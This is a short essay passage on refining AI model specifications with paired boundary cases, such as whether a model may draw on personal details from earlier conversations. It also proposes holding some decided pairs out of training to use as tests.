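Infobae describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. The example would be more useful alongside a similar case on the other side of the boundary. To invent one, the person might have mentioned an illness in a different conversation, and the specification could say whether the model should bring it up. A search for disagreements could suggest such pairs, and someone with authority over the document would decide each case and record the reason.

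Who has that authority is partly a political question. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people whose views largely matched the specification. OpenAI changed the specification in response to some of the differences, but a survey can't settle literal disagreements.

Training on many such cases would bring back the risk that the model learns shortcuts or applies narrow lessons too broadly. A developer could therefore keep some of the decided pairs out of training and use them only as tests. If a model that has learned only the written reasons gets both sides of these pairs right, the reasons are enough for that concept. If it fails on one side, the developer knows where to add examples.
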